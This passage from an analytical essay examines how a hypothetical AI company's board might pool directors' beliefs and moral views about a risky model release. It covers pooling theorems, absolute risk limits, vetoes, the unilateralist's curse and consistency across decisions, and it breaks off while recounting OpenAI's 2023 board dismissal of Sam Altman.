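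Mongin's argument shows only that F and G's agreement does not settle the matter, not that they should delay. The figure of 12.8 does not settle it either, since it comes mostly from a combination of views that nobody holds. Their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100, so they should find out why. If the evidence supports 0.1 per cent, both can favour release for compatible reasons. If it supports 10 per cent, F will expect a loss 50 times the benefit and want to delay, while G will still want to release. They would then discover a moral disagreement that their agreement on release had concealed.

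### Why beliefs and values are hard to combine separately

A cleverer kind of averaging might seem to solve the problem, but Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, showed that it cannot do so in general. They considered groups that choose by expected value, as F and G's company does, and that meet four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
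- The group's values depend only on its members' values.
- The way the group combines beliefs respects unanimity.
- The group never chooses an option when its members would all be better satisfied with another.

They proved that such a group must always adopt the beliefs of one particular member. F and G's board, for example, would have to let either F or G dictate the company's view of the risk.

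In 1995 Mongin proved a related result without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. He assumed that the members and the group all maximise expected value, and that the members' beliefs and values vary enough. If the group respects every unanimous strict preference, its beliefs or its values must be those of a single member. Under a stronger Pareto principle, which also covers cases where some members are indifferent, the group cannot have consistent preferences.

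The proof applies the Pareto principle whether or not members share their reasons for a preference. Mongin therefore considered limiting the principle to cases where members agree about both the probabilities and the values behind their preference. The theorem then no longer applies, so methods that do not favour a single member become possible. But he was not satisfied with this version, because the urn example shows that people can agree about a probability and all be wrong in a way that an observer could detect.

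A group could instead keep the Pareto principle and give up the idea that it has one set of beliefs and one set of values. F and G could each work out the overall value of release and average the two answers. Each thinks release is better by half the benefit, so the average favours release. But the choice may then depend on how much detail the group uses to describe the possibilities. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two friends, Jasper and Kamal, deciding whether to see a film called *Ocean*. Jasper hopes for a nature documentary and Kamal for a casino heist, and each thinks the film is probably the kind he hopes for. If they average how much each expects to enjoy the evening, they go. If they treat the two kinds of film as separate possibilities and average their credences in each and how much they would enjoy each, they stay at home. Adding more detail can reverse such a decision repeatedly.

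A third reply is to give up on a single number, keep F's risk with F's weight and G's risk with G's weight, and act only when both pairs recommend the same thing. This respects the directors' agreement but gives no answer when they disagree. In the worked example, the credence in R would be 0.81 on A's view and 0.16 on everyone else's, and the company would still not know what to do. It could break the deadlock by choosing the option whose worst evaluation is best. That would delay the model, because A's −7.53 is the worst evaluation of release, and any one sufficiently alarmed director could always force a delay in this way. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that an expert who knows how such a method works can submit an extreme credence and make the group's range of credences almost useless.

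Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks what a group must do to be rational over time as well as in a single decision. Its preferences should follow expected value and change in the standard way when it learns something. He shows that this is possible and that, if the method also meets a minimal version of the Pareto principle and never jumps abruptly, the group must average its members' values and pool their beliefs geometrically. If F and G count equally, this gives a risk of about 1 per cent and a weight of 252.5, so the expected loss is about 2.6 times the benefit. The company would still refuse to release, though by a smaller margin.

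For a board that decides on behalf of other people, limiting the Pareto principle seems to have the fewest drawbacks of these replies. Directors would have to check whether they agree about the risk before they treat their agreement about the decision as a reason for it, and they should do that anyway.

### Weighting by expertise

Equal weights can look unreasonable when some directors know much more than others. On P, the board may be able to find out who they are. It could ask directors to forecast things it can check within months, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard, and score each forecast by the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a credence of 0.8 scores 0.04 and a credence of 0.2 scores 0.64, so lower is better. This measure, the Brier score, also encourages honesty,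 because a director gets her best expected score by reporting what she really believes. The scores could show which directors are habitually overconfident, though they will not directly show who is right about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

Using such scores creates a mathematical problem. If the board pools every claim linearly, it must use the same weights for each, or its credences may become incoherent. A director with triple weight on the safety tests would then have triple weight on morality too. The board can avoid this by pooling P and Q separately, with different weights, and multiplying the results.

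The company's decision could then depend on whom the board considers an expert. Suppose the board pools Q with equal weights but gives one director 60 per cent of the weight on P and the others 10 per cent each. If that director is B, the pooled credence in P is 0.69, the credence in R is about 0.40, and the company delays the model. If it is C, the credence in P is 0.39, the credence in R is just under 0.23, and the company narrowly decides to release it. The board should therefore choose its experts by their record, before it hears what they think of this model.

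Some people have studied the moral arguments about Q more carefully than others, and they may notice considerations that an engineer would miss. A philosopher might point out, for instance, that a strict limit on the risk of each release doesn't address the total risk of twenty releases. But someone can know the arguments and still reach the wrong conclusion, and nobody can check a moral philosopher's record the way a company can check a forecaster's. Some well-read people defend absolute limits, and others defend balancing. A specialist can influence the board through what she says in the discussion, where the other members can judge it, without getting extra weight afterwards.

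Philosophers have a similar debate about what to do when somebody equally capable disagrees with you. Elkin and Pettigrew recount an example by David Christensen in which two friends work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Christensen argues that neither can dismiss the other's answer merely because it is different; they would need a reason that does not depend on the disputed calculation. By the same reasoning, A cannot reduce B's weight on Q just because B rejects Q. She could if B had not read the board papers, or if B stood to earn a large bonus from the release.

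This rule has limits. In an example by Jennifer Lackey, a colleague named Harry insists that two and two do not make four, and it is sensible to conclude that something is wrong with him. If a director said that the deaths of strangers did not matter at all, the others could reasonably give that opinion no weight. But many thoughtful people believe that benefits can outweigh a 1 in 1,000 risk, so that view should not be dismissed in the same way. Equal weights on Q therefore seem the best starting point for this board. It would also take a fairly large change in the weights to alter the result. If the board pools R directly, A's weight would have to fall from 20 per cent to below 11 per cent before the company released the model.

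### Letting moral credences depend on the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, suggest that weights on moral theories should also vary with the circumstances. They treat the share of people who support a theory as the group's credence in it, and reduce that credence for any action the theory cannot assess reliably. For example, a theory that judges actions by their consequences should count for less when nobody can predict the consequences.

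Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. It can save either a store of scarce insulin, on which many patients may depend, or one unconscious patient. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level theory, which uses moral rules where it has them and consequences otherwise. The robot has little computing power, so its forecasts are poor. But the two-level theory has a simple rule about saving lives that covers the patient, so the robot's credence in that theory rises when it evaluates saving the patient.

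| | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: score | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level theory: score | 4 | 3 |
| Act utilitarianism: adjusted credence | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Two-level theory: adjusted credence | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Saving the insulin ranks higher under both theories, but the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. A university could admit women at a higher rate than men in every department and still admit men at a higher rate overall, if more women applied to the departments hardest to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that overruling the theories' shared ranking is not necessarily a mistake.

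The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the overall rates at such a university would be misleading. The rates within each department would be a better guide to whether it treated women fairly, which suggests following the ranking that the theories share. Doubts about the consequences also seem to fit more naturally in the scores. If the robot cannot tell whether the insulin will save many lives, it can lower the expected value of saving the insulin and leave its credences in the theories unchanged. The robot would then never overrule a ranking that all its theories share.

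A board should be especially careful about adjusting credences in this way. B might say that the model's benefits are fairly predictable, so balancing deserves full weight, while A might say that they are speculative, so it deserves less. An absolute limit may also be no easier to apply than balancing. Szabo and Modgil assume that a machine can follow moral rules easily and reliably, but the safety bar requires an estimate of a very small probability, which may be as hard to produce as a forecast of the benefits.

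### The moral choices inside a formula

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's opinions can never replace moral reasoning, because somebody has to decide whose opinions to include, how to measure and weigh them, and which procedure to use. Their example is a system deciding whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a historic image of war that shows a naked child. Removing the post respects the norm about protecting children, while keeping it preserves a historical record and public access to that record. If the system counts the considerations for each option, it keeps the post by two to one, but if a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is acceptable.

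The board's calculations involve similar choices. Linear pooling lets one director with a strong conviction prevail over four who mildly disagree with her, while the median lets the four prevail. Extra caution on behalf of the people at risk is a reason to prefer linear pooling in this case, but the same method would also let a lone director prevail if she were extremely confident that the model was safe and her colleagues had mild doubts. Choosing 10 and 3 units is also a moral judgment about how much worse it is to release a model wrongly than to delay one needlessly. With 10 and 5 units, the threshold would be one third, and the linear pool of R would favour release.

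Baum and Slavkovik ask groups that combine opinions to state their assumptions openly and let others challenge and revise them, rather than to stop combining opinions. For the board, this means recording each director's credences, the weights and the scale along with the pooled result, so that readers of the minutes can see how much of the decision came from the evidence and how much from the formula.

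## Making room for directors who hold an absolute limit

The pooling calculations treat releasing a dangerous model as a finite loss of 10 units and a safe release as a gain of 3. A, the absolutist who wants to delay, can refuse to assign any finite loss, because a large enough benefit would then outweigh it. But nobody knows whether a release will end in catastrophe, so she still has to explain how her limit applies when a release only might cross it.

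### Why the limit cannot be zero

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways an absolutist could treat the risk of crossing a limit. The absolutist could forbid an act if there is any chance that it crosses the limit, only if it is certain to, or only if the chance is above some threshold.

A ban on any chance at all would rule out far more than driving a friend to the airport. Huemer points out that whatever you do today might break a promise you made years ago and forgot, so if you may never risk breaking a promise, you may never do anything. Similarly, releasing an update to a spelling checker could contribute to a catastrophe by some far-fetched route, and so could holding it back, which means the rule would forbid all of a board's options.

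A variant described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids the deadlock by always choosing the option with the lowest chance of crossing the limit, using benefits only to break ties. This rule often makes terrible choices. A company following it would give up a cure for cancer to cut the risk of crossing the limit from one in a billion to one in two billion.

If the limit forbids only actions that are certain to violate it, it has the opposite fault and would never apply, because no safety test will ever show that a model is certain to cause a catastrophe.

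That leaves a threshold, such as the safety bar of 1 in 1,000. Nobody can show that this number is right and 1 in 900 is wrong, but the directors can defend its rough size by asking how it would work as a standing policy. A bar of 1 in 10 would stop almost nothing, and the company could never show that a model met a bar of 1 in a billion. B and D will point out that this argument relies on weighing benefits against drawbacks. A can accept that, since weighing them once to set a limit is different from weighing them again whenever a profitable model is ready.

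The board also has to decide which estimate of the risk the bar applies to. C has a credence of 0.8 that the risk is below the bar. Suppose that C thinks the risk is 0.02 per cent if the safeguards work as designed, which is 80 per cent likely, and 0.5 per cent if they do not. C's overall probability of catastrophe is then

0.8 × 0.02% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 0.116%

This is above the bar, even though C thinks the risk is most likely far below it. If the bar applies to the overall probability, C should accept P (the claim that the risk is above the bar) instead of rejecting it.

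### Small risks that add up

A threshold also has a problem with repeated risks. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) describes two skiers heading down a mountain on different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. You believe you should shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose, but may never shoot one who has no idea of the danger. You can't tell which kind either skier is.

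Suppose your threshold is a 10 per cent chance of killing an innocent skier, and each of two skiers has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one. But if you shoot both, the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent, so it seems that you may not shoot both. You could reply that each shot is a separate act within the limit. But suppose you could hit both skiers with one bullet. That would be a single act with a 15 per cent risk, and it is hard to believe that using two bullets instead would make shooting both permissible.

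Huemer thinks the threshold conflicts with a plausible principle that if each of two acts is fine whether or not you do the other, then it is fine to do both. The principle does not cover a bomb technician who can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but would set it off by cutting both, because cutting one wire changes what happens when she cuts the other. The two skiers do not affect each other in this way.

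An AI company can run into the same difficulty without noticing. If it releases ten models, each with an independent 0.08 per cent risk of catastrophe, every model meets the bar of 0.1 per cent. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9992¹⁰, or about 0.8 per cent, eight times the bar. To keep the total risk of ten releases within 0.1 per cent, the company would have to hold each to about 0.01 per cent.

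Huemer argues that the limit should not apply to the total risk, using the example of criminal trials. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance that they were innocent was a thousandth of the permitted threshold, they would almost certainly punish somebody innocent over millions of trials. A limit on the total would therefore rule out almost any system of criminal justice. It is also unclear whose risks to add together. If jurors have to count every other jury's risks, the standard of proof must rise with each trial. If they count only their own, a juror who has served before may need to be 99 per cent sure of guilt while the person beside her needs to be only 95 per cent sure.

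Companies would face similar oddities. If each counted only its own risks, a new company could release a model when an older company could not release an identical one, because the older company had used up its allowance. Even so, a limit on the total seems more reasonable for catastrophes than for trials. A country cannot do without courts, but a company can usually release fewer risky models or make them safer. The public also has good reason to care about the total, since a single catastrophe could kill them.

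Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, offer another defence of the threshold, arguing that it can avoid these dilemmas if the limit is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to the 8 per cent chance that you will wrongly kill him. Nobody faces a 15 per cent chance, so you may shoot both.

Huemer objects that a limit on each person's risk would permit much worse acts than it forbids. Suppose a soldier in a just war could end it in either of two ways, each of which would save many more people than it killed. He could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or he could have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the limit is 10 per cent, he may destroy the city but may not shoot the brother. Similarly,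 a product that was certain to kill 1,000 of its two million users would be within a limit of 0.1 per cent per person, provided that nobody could tell in advance which users would die.

The individual approach also fails to solve the company's problem. The skiers are different people, whereas every release would expose the same people to the risk of a worldwide catastrophe. Ten releases, each with a risk of 0.08 per cent, would expose each person to a total risk of about 0.8 per cent, and each could object to that total. An absolutist board should therefore set two limits, one for each release and one for all the releases in a period such as a year or a decade.

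### Putting a cap on benefits

Huemer himself suggests giving up absolute limits. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with a large but finite weight *W*, a violation with probability *p* counts with weight *p* × *W*, and risks add up without paradox. B and D, the balancing directors, could accept this, but A could not accept it without conceding the argument, because a large enough benefit could then justify even a catastrophe that is sure to happen.

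A board can keep the limit and still calculate expected value. Suppose the benefits of an act can approach a value of 100 but never exceed it, however many people it helps, and a violation counts as −1,000. An act that is certain to violate the limit is then never justified, because even the greatest benefits would leave the total at about −900. But a 10 per cent chance of a violation counts as only 0.1 × −1,000 = −100, so large enough benefits can justify any risk below 10 per cent. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend an approach of this kind.

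To use it, the board must decide what counts as a violation. If a violation means causing a catastrophe, a ceiling of 10 per cent is a hundred times higher than the company's safety bar of 0.1 per cent. The company could match that bar by assigning a catastrophe a value of −100,000. A release with benefits close to 100 could then carry a risk of almost 0.1 per cent, and one with benefits of 40 could carry only 0.04 per cent.

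However, Q (the claim that no benefit justifies a risk above the bar) forbids imposing the risk, whether or not a catastrophe follows. Many people would agree that someone who fires a gun into a crowd and happens to miss has still wronged the people in it. On this reading, the company violates the limit as soon as it releases a model whose risk is above the bar, so the decision depends on how likely P is to be true. If a violation is valued at −1,000, an absolutist should refuse the release unless her credence in P is below 10 per cent.

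This would change the worked example. A's credence in P is 0.9 and C's and E's are 0.2, so all three absolutists should prefer to delay. C and E wanted to release the model because they thought its risk was probably below the bar, but a 20 per cent chance of breaking an absolute limit is high. If a violation counted as only −400, the ceiling would be 25 per cent and they could still favour release. The directors therefore need to agree on where the bar is and how sure they must be that a model meets it.

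A might accept this translation of her view as a calculating device. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that such numbers can represent which acts are permissible without explaining why, so she need not believe that a wrong is just a very large loss. The calculation also lets her take ordinary small risks and treat some limits as stricter than others by assigning lower values to violations of the stricter ones. She might still dislike that it permits more risk when the benefits are greater, even though there is a ceiling.

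The cap itself is harder to defend. Once a model's benefits are worth 95, also curing a serious disease can add at most 5, even though the cure would matter just as much to the patients. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, agree that capping lesser values looks more promising than giving lives infinite value, but argue that it creates many problems of its own.

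The accumulation problem also returns. Suppose a catastrophe counts as −100,000, and the company has ten models, each with benefits of 90 and a risk of 0.08 per cent. Each release has a value of 90 − 80 = 10, so it passes. If the board considers all ten together, the benefits are still capped at 100 but the expected harm is about 800, so the group fails. Even with the cap, then, the board must choose whether to judge releases separately or as a group. The cap is most useful for helping B and D see that they disagree with the absolutists over whether the value of benefits has a ceiling.

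### Building a limit into the board's rules

The directors can agree on an arrangement without agreeing about the theory. These are the results of five arrangements in the worked example, using the directors' original judgments.

| Arrangement | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The board adopts the limit in advance and weighs benefits only below it | A, B and D find the risk above the bar | Delay |
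| Any director can veto a release | A objects | Delay |
| Exceeding the limit takes four votes | Only B and D would knowingly exceed it | Delay |
| A committee of three judges safety alone | Seven of the ten possible committees find the risk above the bar | Usually delay |
| The board looks for an option everyone can accept | It finds a limited release with a risk below the bar | Limited release |

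Adopting the limit in advance settles Q before anyone knows which models it will affect. Barrett and Schmidt explain why directors who are not absolutists might also support this. A utilitarian may believe that torture could be right in an extraordinary emergency and still want the government never to use it, because officials would be far more likely to torture someone when they should not. B and D could support a fixed limit for a similar reason if they expect the board to exaggerate a model's benefits whenever a launch is close. Pressure from directors who wanted the release would then shift to P, the only question left open, so it would help to have someone with no stake in the launch estimate the risk.

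A rule that lets four directors vote to exceed the limit is less rigid, but its effect depends on how the motion is worded. Suppose the board has found that the risk is above the bar, and the chair asks whether to exceed the limit. A, C and E all accept Q, so they should vote no, and the motion gets only two votes. If the chair instead asks whether to release the model, C and E may vote yes because they still think the risk is low, and the motion passes with four. The motion should therefore require directors to assume that the board's finding about the risk is correct. A could add that a limit four colleagues can set aside is only a safeguard, not an absolute limit, though it is a stronger safeguard than a simple majority.

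A safety committee judges only whether each option's risk is below the limit, and the full board then chooses among the options the committee has cleared. Benefits therefore count only for options below the limit, even if some directors do not believe in absolute limits. B and D could sit on such a committee and stop a release they favour, because they would be judging only the risk. If the company instead asked the committee whether to release the model, no committee of three would stop it, since A would never get a second vote. OpenAI's safety committee has broader power, because it can stop a release even when the model meets the company's thresholds.

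### What a veto costs

A veto gives an absolutist the most protection, but it also lets any one director's mistake block a good decision. Suppose a release is sound and each of the five directors has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to it. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If it took three objections to block the release, the chance of wrongly blocking it would be under 1 per cent.

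A veto is much better at stopping bad releases. The comparison of errors below assumes that each director has a 70 per cent chance of recognising an unsound release.

| Objections needed to stop a release | Sound releases wrongly stopped | Unsound releases wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One (a veto) | 41% | 0.2% |
| Two | 8% | 3% |
| Three (a majority) | 0.9% | 16% |

The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how often unsound proposals reach the board. If half of the proposed releases are unsound, requiring two objections leads to the least expected harm when a wrongful release is between about 0.6 and 12 times as bad as a wrongful delay, a range that includes the earlier scale of 10 units against 3. Above 12, the veto is best. If only one proposal in ten is unsound, the veto is best only when a wrongful release is at least about 100 times as bad.

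A may say that a catastrophe is far more than 100 times as bad as a delay. B can answer that a release is unsound if its risk is above the bar, and that most unsound releases would not end in catastrophe. If the directors all relied on the same flawed safety report, a veto would add little protection.

Barrett and Schmidt discuss the same trade-off for laws. Suppose a government enforces only laws that no reasonable person rejects. If at least one reasonable person can always tell when a law is unjustified, the government will never enforce an unjustified law, but it will also fail to enforce many good ones. Barrett and Schmidt do not think avoiding unjustified laws is enough to justify the rule, because failing to enforce good laws may be the more serious error.

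A temporary veto would be less disruptive. The board could let any one director delay a release for 30 days by explaining why the risk may be above the bar, and require a second objection for a longer delay. On the figures above, this would delay the average sound release by about 12 days. A could hold up the model for a month and use the time to ask for another test, but she would have to persuade one colleague to object before she could extend the delay.

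### When one person can act alone

Requiring too few people to agree can be dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take an action that affects all the others. They show that if each member relies on her own judgment, the group will act more often than it should, even if every member wants only what is best for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It happens because the person who acts tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm or overestimates the benefit.

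Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, opens with a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse. The winner is the bidder who thought the item was worth the most, and the lower bids suggest that she may have paid too much.

When anybody can act alone, one mistaken enthusiast can cause a bad release. Suppose five companies have each built the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for the veto, which lets one mistaken objector block a good release.

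Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay arguing against them, notes that they concede history does not clearly support the principle. The record might be mixed because acting alone can sometimes do good. If an employee publishes test results that her company has hidden, the public may be glad that she did not wait for her colleagues to agree.

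A board can reduce the danger by making it easier to stop a release than to start one. For instance, a single executive might be allowed to switch off a model that is behaving dangerously, but not to publish its weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. The company can turn a model back on the next day, but it cannot recall copies from strangers' computers. The more likely an action is to be irreversible, the stronger the case for requiring several people to approve it.

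A rival could still release a similar model. B and D may argue that A's veto then deprives the company of the model's benefits without making anyone safer. That is a good reason for the board to seek an agreement with other developers. A may still think the company should not impose the risk itself, whatever its rivals do.

### An option that both sides can accept

Vetoes seem less harmful when the board has more than two options. Barrett and Schmidt imagine two reasonable people assessing three possible laws and the option of having no law.

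| | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 | No law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's view | Acceptable | Excellent | Disastrous | Disastrous |
| Second person's view | Acceptable | Disastrous | Excellent | Disastrous |

A government that could enforce only a law that was everybody's first choice would have to go without a law, which both people think would be disastrous. It can choose Law 1 if it can enforce any law that both find good enough. Barrett and Schmidt add that a person who was about equally confident in the two moral views would probably choose Law 1 too, even though she would know it was not the best option on either view.

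The company's equivalent of Law 1 could be a limited release. Suppose A thinks a full release carries a 0.15 per cent risk, but that releasing the model only to hospitals and universities the company has checked would reduce this to 0.03 per cent. B and D would get some of the benefits now, and A could agree because the risk would be below the bar. A might still prefer to wait, and B might find the restrictions frustrating, but neither would think the decision disastrous.

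The compromise has to treat A's limit as absolute. A release with a 0.12 per cent risk still crosses it, so she has no more reason to accept that release than one with a 0.15 per cent risk. She can compromise on who gets access, how long the restrictions last, and how much the company spends on testing. The board should therefore look for the most beneficial option with a risk below her limit, instead of settling on a risk midway between those the directors prefer.

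Such an option will not always exist. The risk may come from a capability that even a few users could misuse, or from somebody stealing the model before its release. If a pandemic were spreading and the model could help stop it, B could argue, as Barrett and Schmidt do about governments, that the stakes were high enough to override an objection. A would reply that an absolute limit is meant for exactly such cases.

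### Does the strictest director govern?

B and D can complain that these arrangements let the most restrictive member decide for everyone. The complaint is strongest against a permanent veto, because adding directors can only make the limit stricter. If one director rejects any risk above 1 in 1,000 and another rejects any above 1 in 10,000, the company has to follow the second.

The complaint resembles the problem of swamping in a single person's moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a robot in a burning building that has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in a theory of absolute duties. The second theory assigns scores thousands of times larger, so it determines which room the robot enters. They compare a theory with this much influence to a dictator, and propose using the median evaluation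 so that extreme scores have less effect.

A board could set its limit in a similar way. Each director would name the highest risk of catastrophe she would ever accept, and the company would adopt the median answer. Suppose A says 1 in 10,000, C and E say 1 in 1,000, and B and D say they have no fixed limit. The median is 1 in 1,000, and A could not lower it by naming 1 in a million. Three of the five directors want a limit at least that strict, so B and D could not fairly say one colleague had imposed it on them.

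The absolutists can also reply that the limit affects very few of the board's decisions. Most, such as where to open an office or whom to hire, carry no serious risk of catastrophe, and the balancing directors lose nothing on those. The reply is less convincing if the company's main business is building models close to the bar. The limit would then affect nearly every important decision, and B and D would have good reason to insist that the board set it by a fair procedure.

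### Complicity, abstention and resignation

Now suppose the board votes only on whether to release the model, and A is outvoted four to one. She may feel complicit in imposing a risk that she thinks nobody has the right to impose.

Whether A can trade votes with B depends on what kind of limit she believes in. Many absolutists accept what philosophers call agent-centred constraints, which give a person a stronger reason not to do something herself than to prevent others from doing it. For example, she may not lie even to prevent several others from lying. Suppose B offers to vote against the next three dangerous releases if A votes for this one. If A's limit is an agent-centred constraint, she should refuse, even though the deal would reduce the total risk. An absolutist who gave priority to minimising the total risk, whoever created it, could accept.

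If A votes against the release, it is hard to say that she has imposed the risk, because the company would have released the model without her. But a company can act only through people, and A may later be asked to help with the release, for example by signing a statement that the model meets the bar or persuading investors to pay for the launch. She can reasonably refuse and stay on the board. Signing a statement she believes is false would be wrong even for someone with no absolute limits.

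If A abstains to avoid complicity, she can bring about the result she opposes. Under the premise-based procedure, P and Q both pass with her votes, and the company delays the model. If she abstains, both votes are tied at two to two, so neither claim passes and the company releases it. Abstaining would also let the release go ahead under a veto rule. A director with a conflict of interest should abstain, but one who merely finds the choice distressing should usually vote.

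Resigning can have the same drawback. If A left and another balancing director replaced her, only C and E would still support Q, and the company would lose its majority for an absolute limit on every later release. She might do more good by staying and raising the problem again when the next model is ready. But if the board kept exceeding the limit, her presence might reassure outsiders that somebody was enforcing it. Resigning would at least stop her from lending her reputation to a safeguard that did not work.

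She should probably resign if her position requires her to cross the limit herself, for example if her colleagues will not excuse her from approving the launch. If she only has to sit on a board that sometimes outvotes her, she may resign, but her limit does not require it. B could face a similar choice after a delay that B believes will lead to patients' deaths. But as a balancing director, B would decide mainly by comparing how much good staying and leaving would do.

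## Recording, carrying out and revising the decision

Suppose the board uses the premise-based procedure, in which its votes on the reasons determine the conclusion, and decides to delay the model. The minutes record that the board accepts P (the risk is above the safety bar) and Q (no benefit justifies exceeding the bar). When the company soon has another model to consider, the directors will have to decide how much weight to give those minutes. They also have to ensure that the delay is carried out, possibly by people who think it is a mistake.

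### Staying consistent from one meeting to the next

The political party that List and Pettit describe has to make its September vote on other spending consistent with its earlier votes on taxes and defence. Suppose the party has three factions of equal size. They all agree that growing tax revenue would pay for the tax cut or the extra defence spending, but not both, and that the party must not borrow the difference.

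| Faction | January: cut taxes? | June: spend more on defence? | September: cut other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By September the party has promised a budget that does not add up, even though no faction has contradicted itself or changed its mind. List and Pettit point out that the party cannot treat the September question as a fresh one. It has to either keep its earlier judgments and cut other spending against the wishes of most members, or go back on one of its promises.

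Somebody has to notice the conflict first. List and Pettit think that many corporate bodies implicitly authorise their directors to keep the organisation consistent, whatever its members' views, though shareholders can still revolt. A board could start by having the company secretary attach any relevant earlier decisions to each new motion.

P is about the risk of one model, so it lapses when engineers change that model or new tests come in. Q applies to every release until the board withdraws it, so if the board finds next quarter that a second model is also above the bar, it has already committed itself to delaying that model too.

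A board can usually rescind its own resolutions, so Q does not legally bind the directors unless the company has also put it in its charter or promised it to a regulator. But if they release the second model, an engineer who lost a bonus over the first delay could fairly ask what had changed. A new test showing that the second model was below the threshold would be a good answer. If the only difference was that the second model would make more money, the company never had an absolute limit.

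### Following, reopening or leaving out the reasons

The simplest policy is to treat Q as settled and apply it to every later model. Staff can then plan around it, and nobody can get the limit waived because a particular model looks attractive. However, this policy keeps the first board's mistakes in force along with its good decisions. The company's principles may also depend on which question came up first, as they do when a board votes on connected claims in sequence.

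A second policy lets the directors reopen Q only by a procedure they fixed in advance. They might require a month's notice, a written argument the board has not already considered, and a meeting held when no model is awaiting release.

They also have to decide how many votes a reversal takes. Suppose one randomly chosen director is replaced each year, the newcomer is equally likely to be an absolutist or a balancing director, and all directors vote according to their own views. If reversing Q takes three votes, the chance that the board could do so is 30 per cent after one year and 45 per cent at some point within two. If it takes four votes, the chance is zero after one year and 6 per cent within two.

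The four-vote rule makes the policy much more stable, but it seems unfair when only three directors adopted Q, because it gives the first board more power than any later one. It would be better to let three directors reverse Q in that case, and to require four votes only if four directors had made Q permanent policy. The notice period would still stop the board from dropping the limit in the same week it wanted to exceed it.

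The third policy is to record only conclusions. The minutes would record that the company will delay the model for six months, but not why. This leaves later directors free to think for themselves, but it does not prevent contradictions. The party's three votes were all about what to do, and they still conflicted. Similarly, a board could in March promise customers a launch date, in June freeze the testing budget, and in September order tests it can neither pay for nor finish in time. Staff also cannot apply an unexplained decision to the next model. For a company that releases one risky model after another, recording the reasons and letting directors reopen them by a fixed procedure seems the best of the three.

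### When new directors arrive

Suppose C, one of the three absolutists, retires and a balancing director takes the seat. The company's moral view has changed if that view is whatever most of its directors currently think. But if it is the view the company adopted by its own procedures, it stays the same until the board votes again.

According to De Haan, what a group can do depends on what its members can do, but many different combinations of members can give it the same ability. By analogy, a company could keep to an absolute limit with five new directors, provided that they understood and applied it. This seems the right way to think about official commitments, since regulators and staff deal with the company and not with C. But it is a poor guide to how the company will handle a question that its policies don't cover, because the new directors will rely on their own views.

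C's retirement is not itself a reason to reject Q. The newcomer should read the earlier arguments and, if unconvinced, ask to reopen the question under the same rules as everyone else.

A company can also keep a principle on paper while losing the people who put it into practice. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she worried that the directors who joined after the board crisis of November 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. A year later, OpenAI told her it would dissolve her team, which studied how to prepare for artificial general intelligence. She thought the company would struggle to achieve its mission without such work. Campbell is not a neutral witness, since she left rather than take another job there, but OpenAI could have made all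 these changes without amending its mission.

### The dismissal that OpenAI could not carry out

The same trial produced detailed evidence about a board decision that lasted only days. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on 16 November 2023 four OpenAI directors unanimously signed a document dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, and naming the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as his interim replacement. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, also the company's chief scientist.

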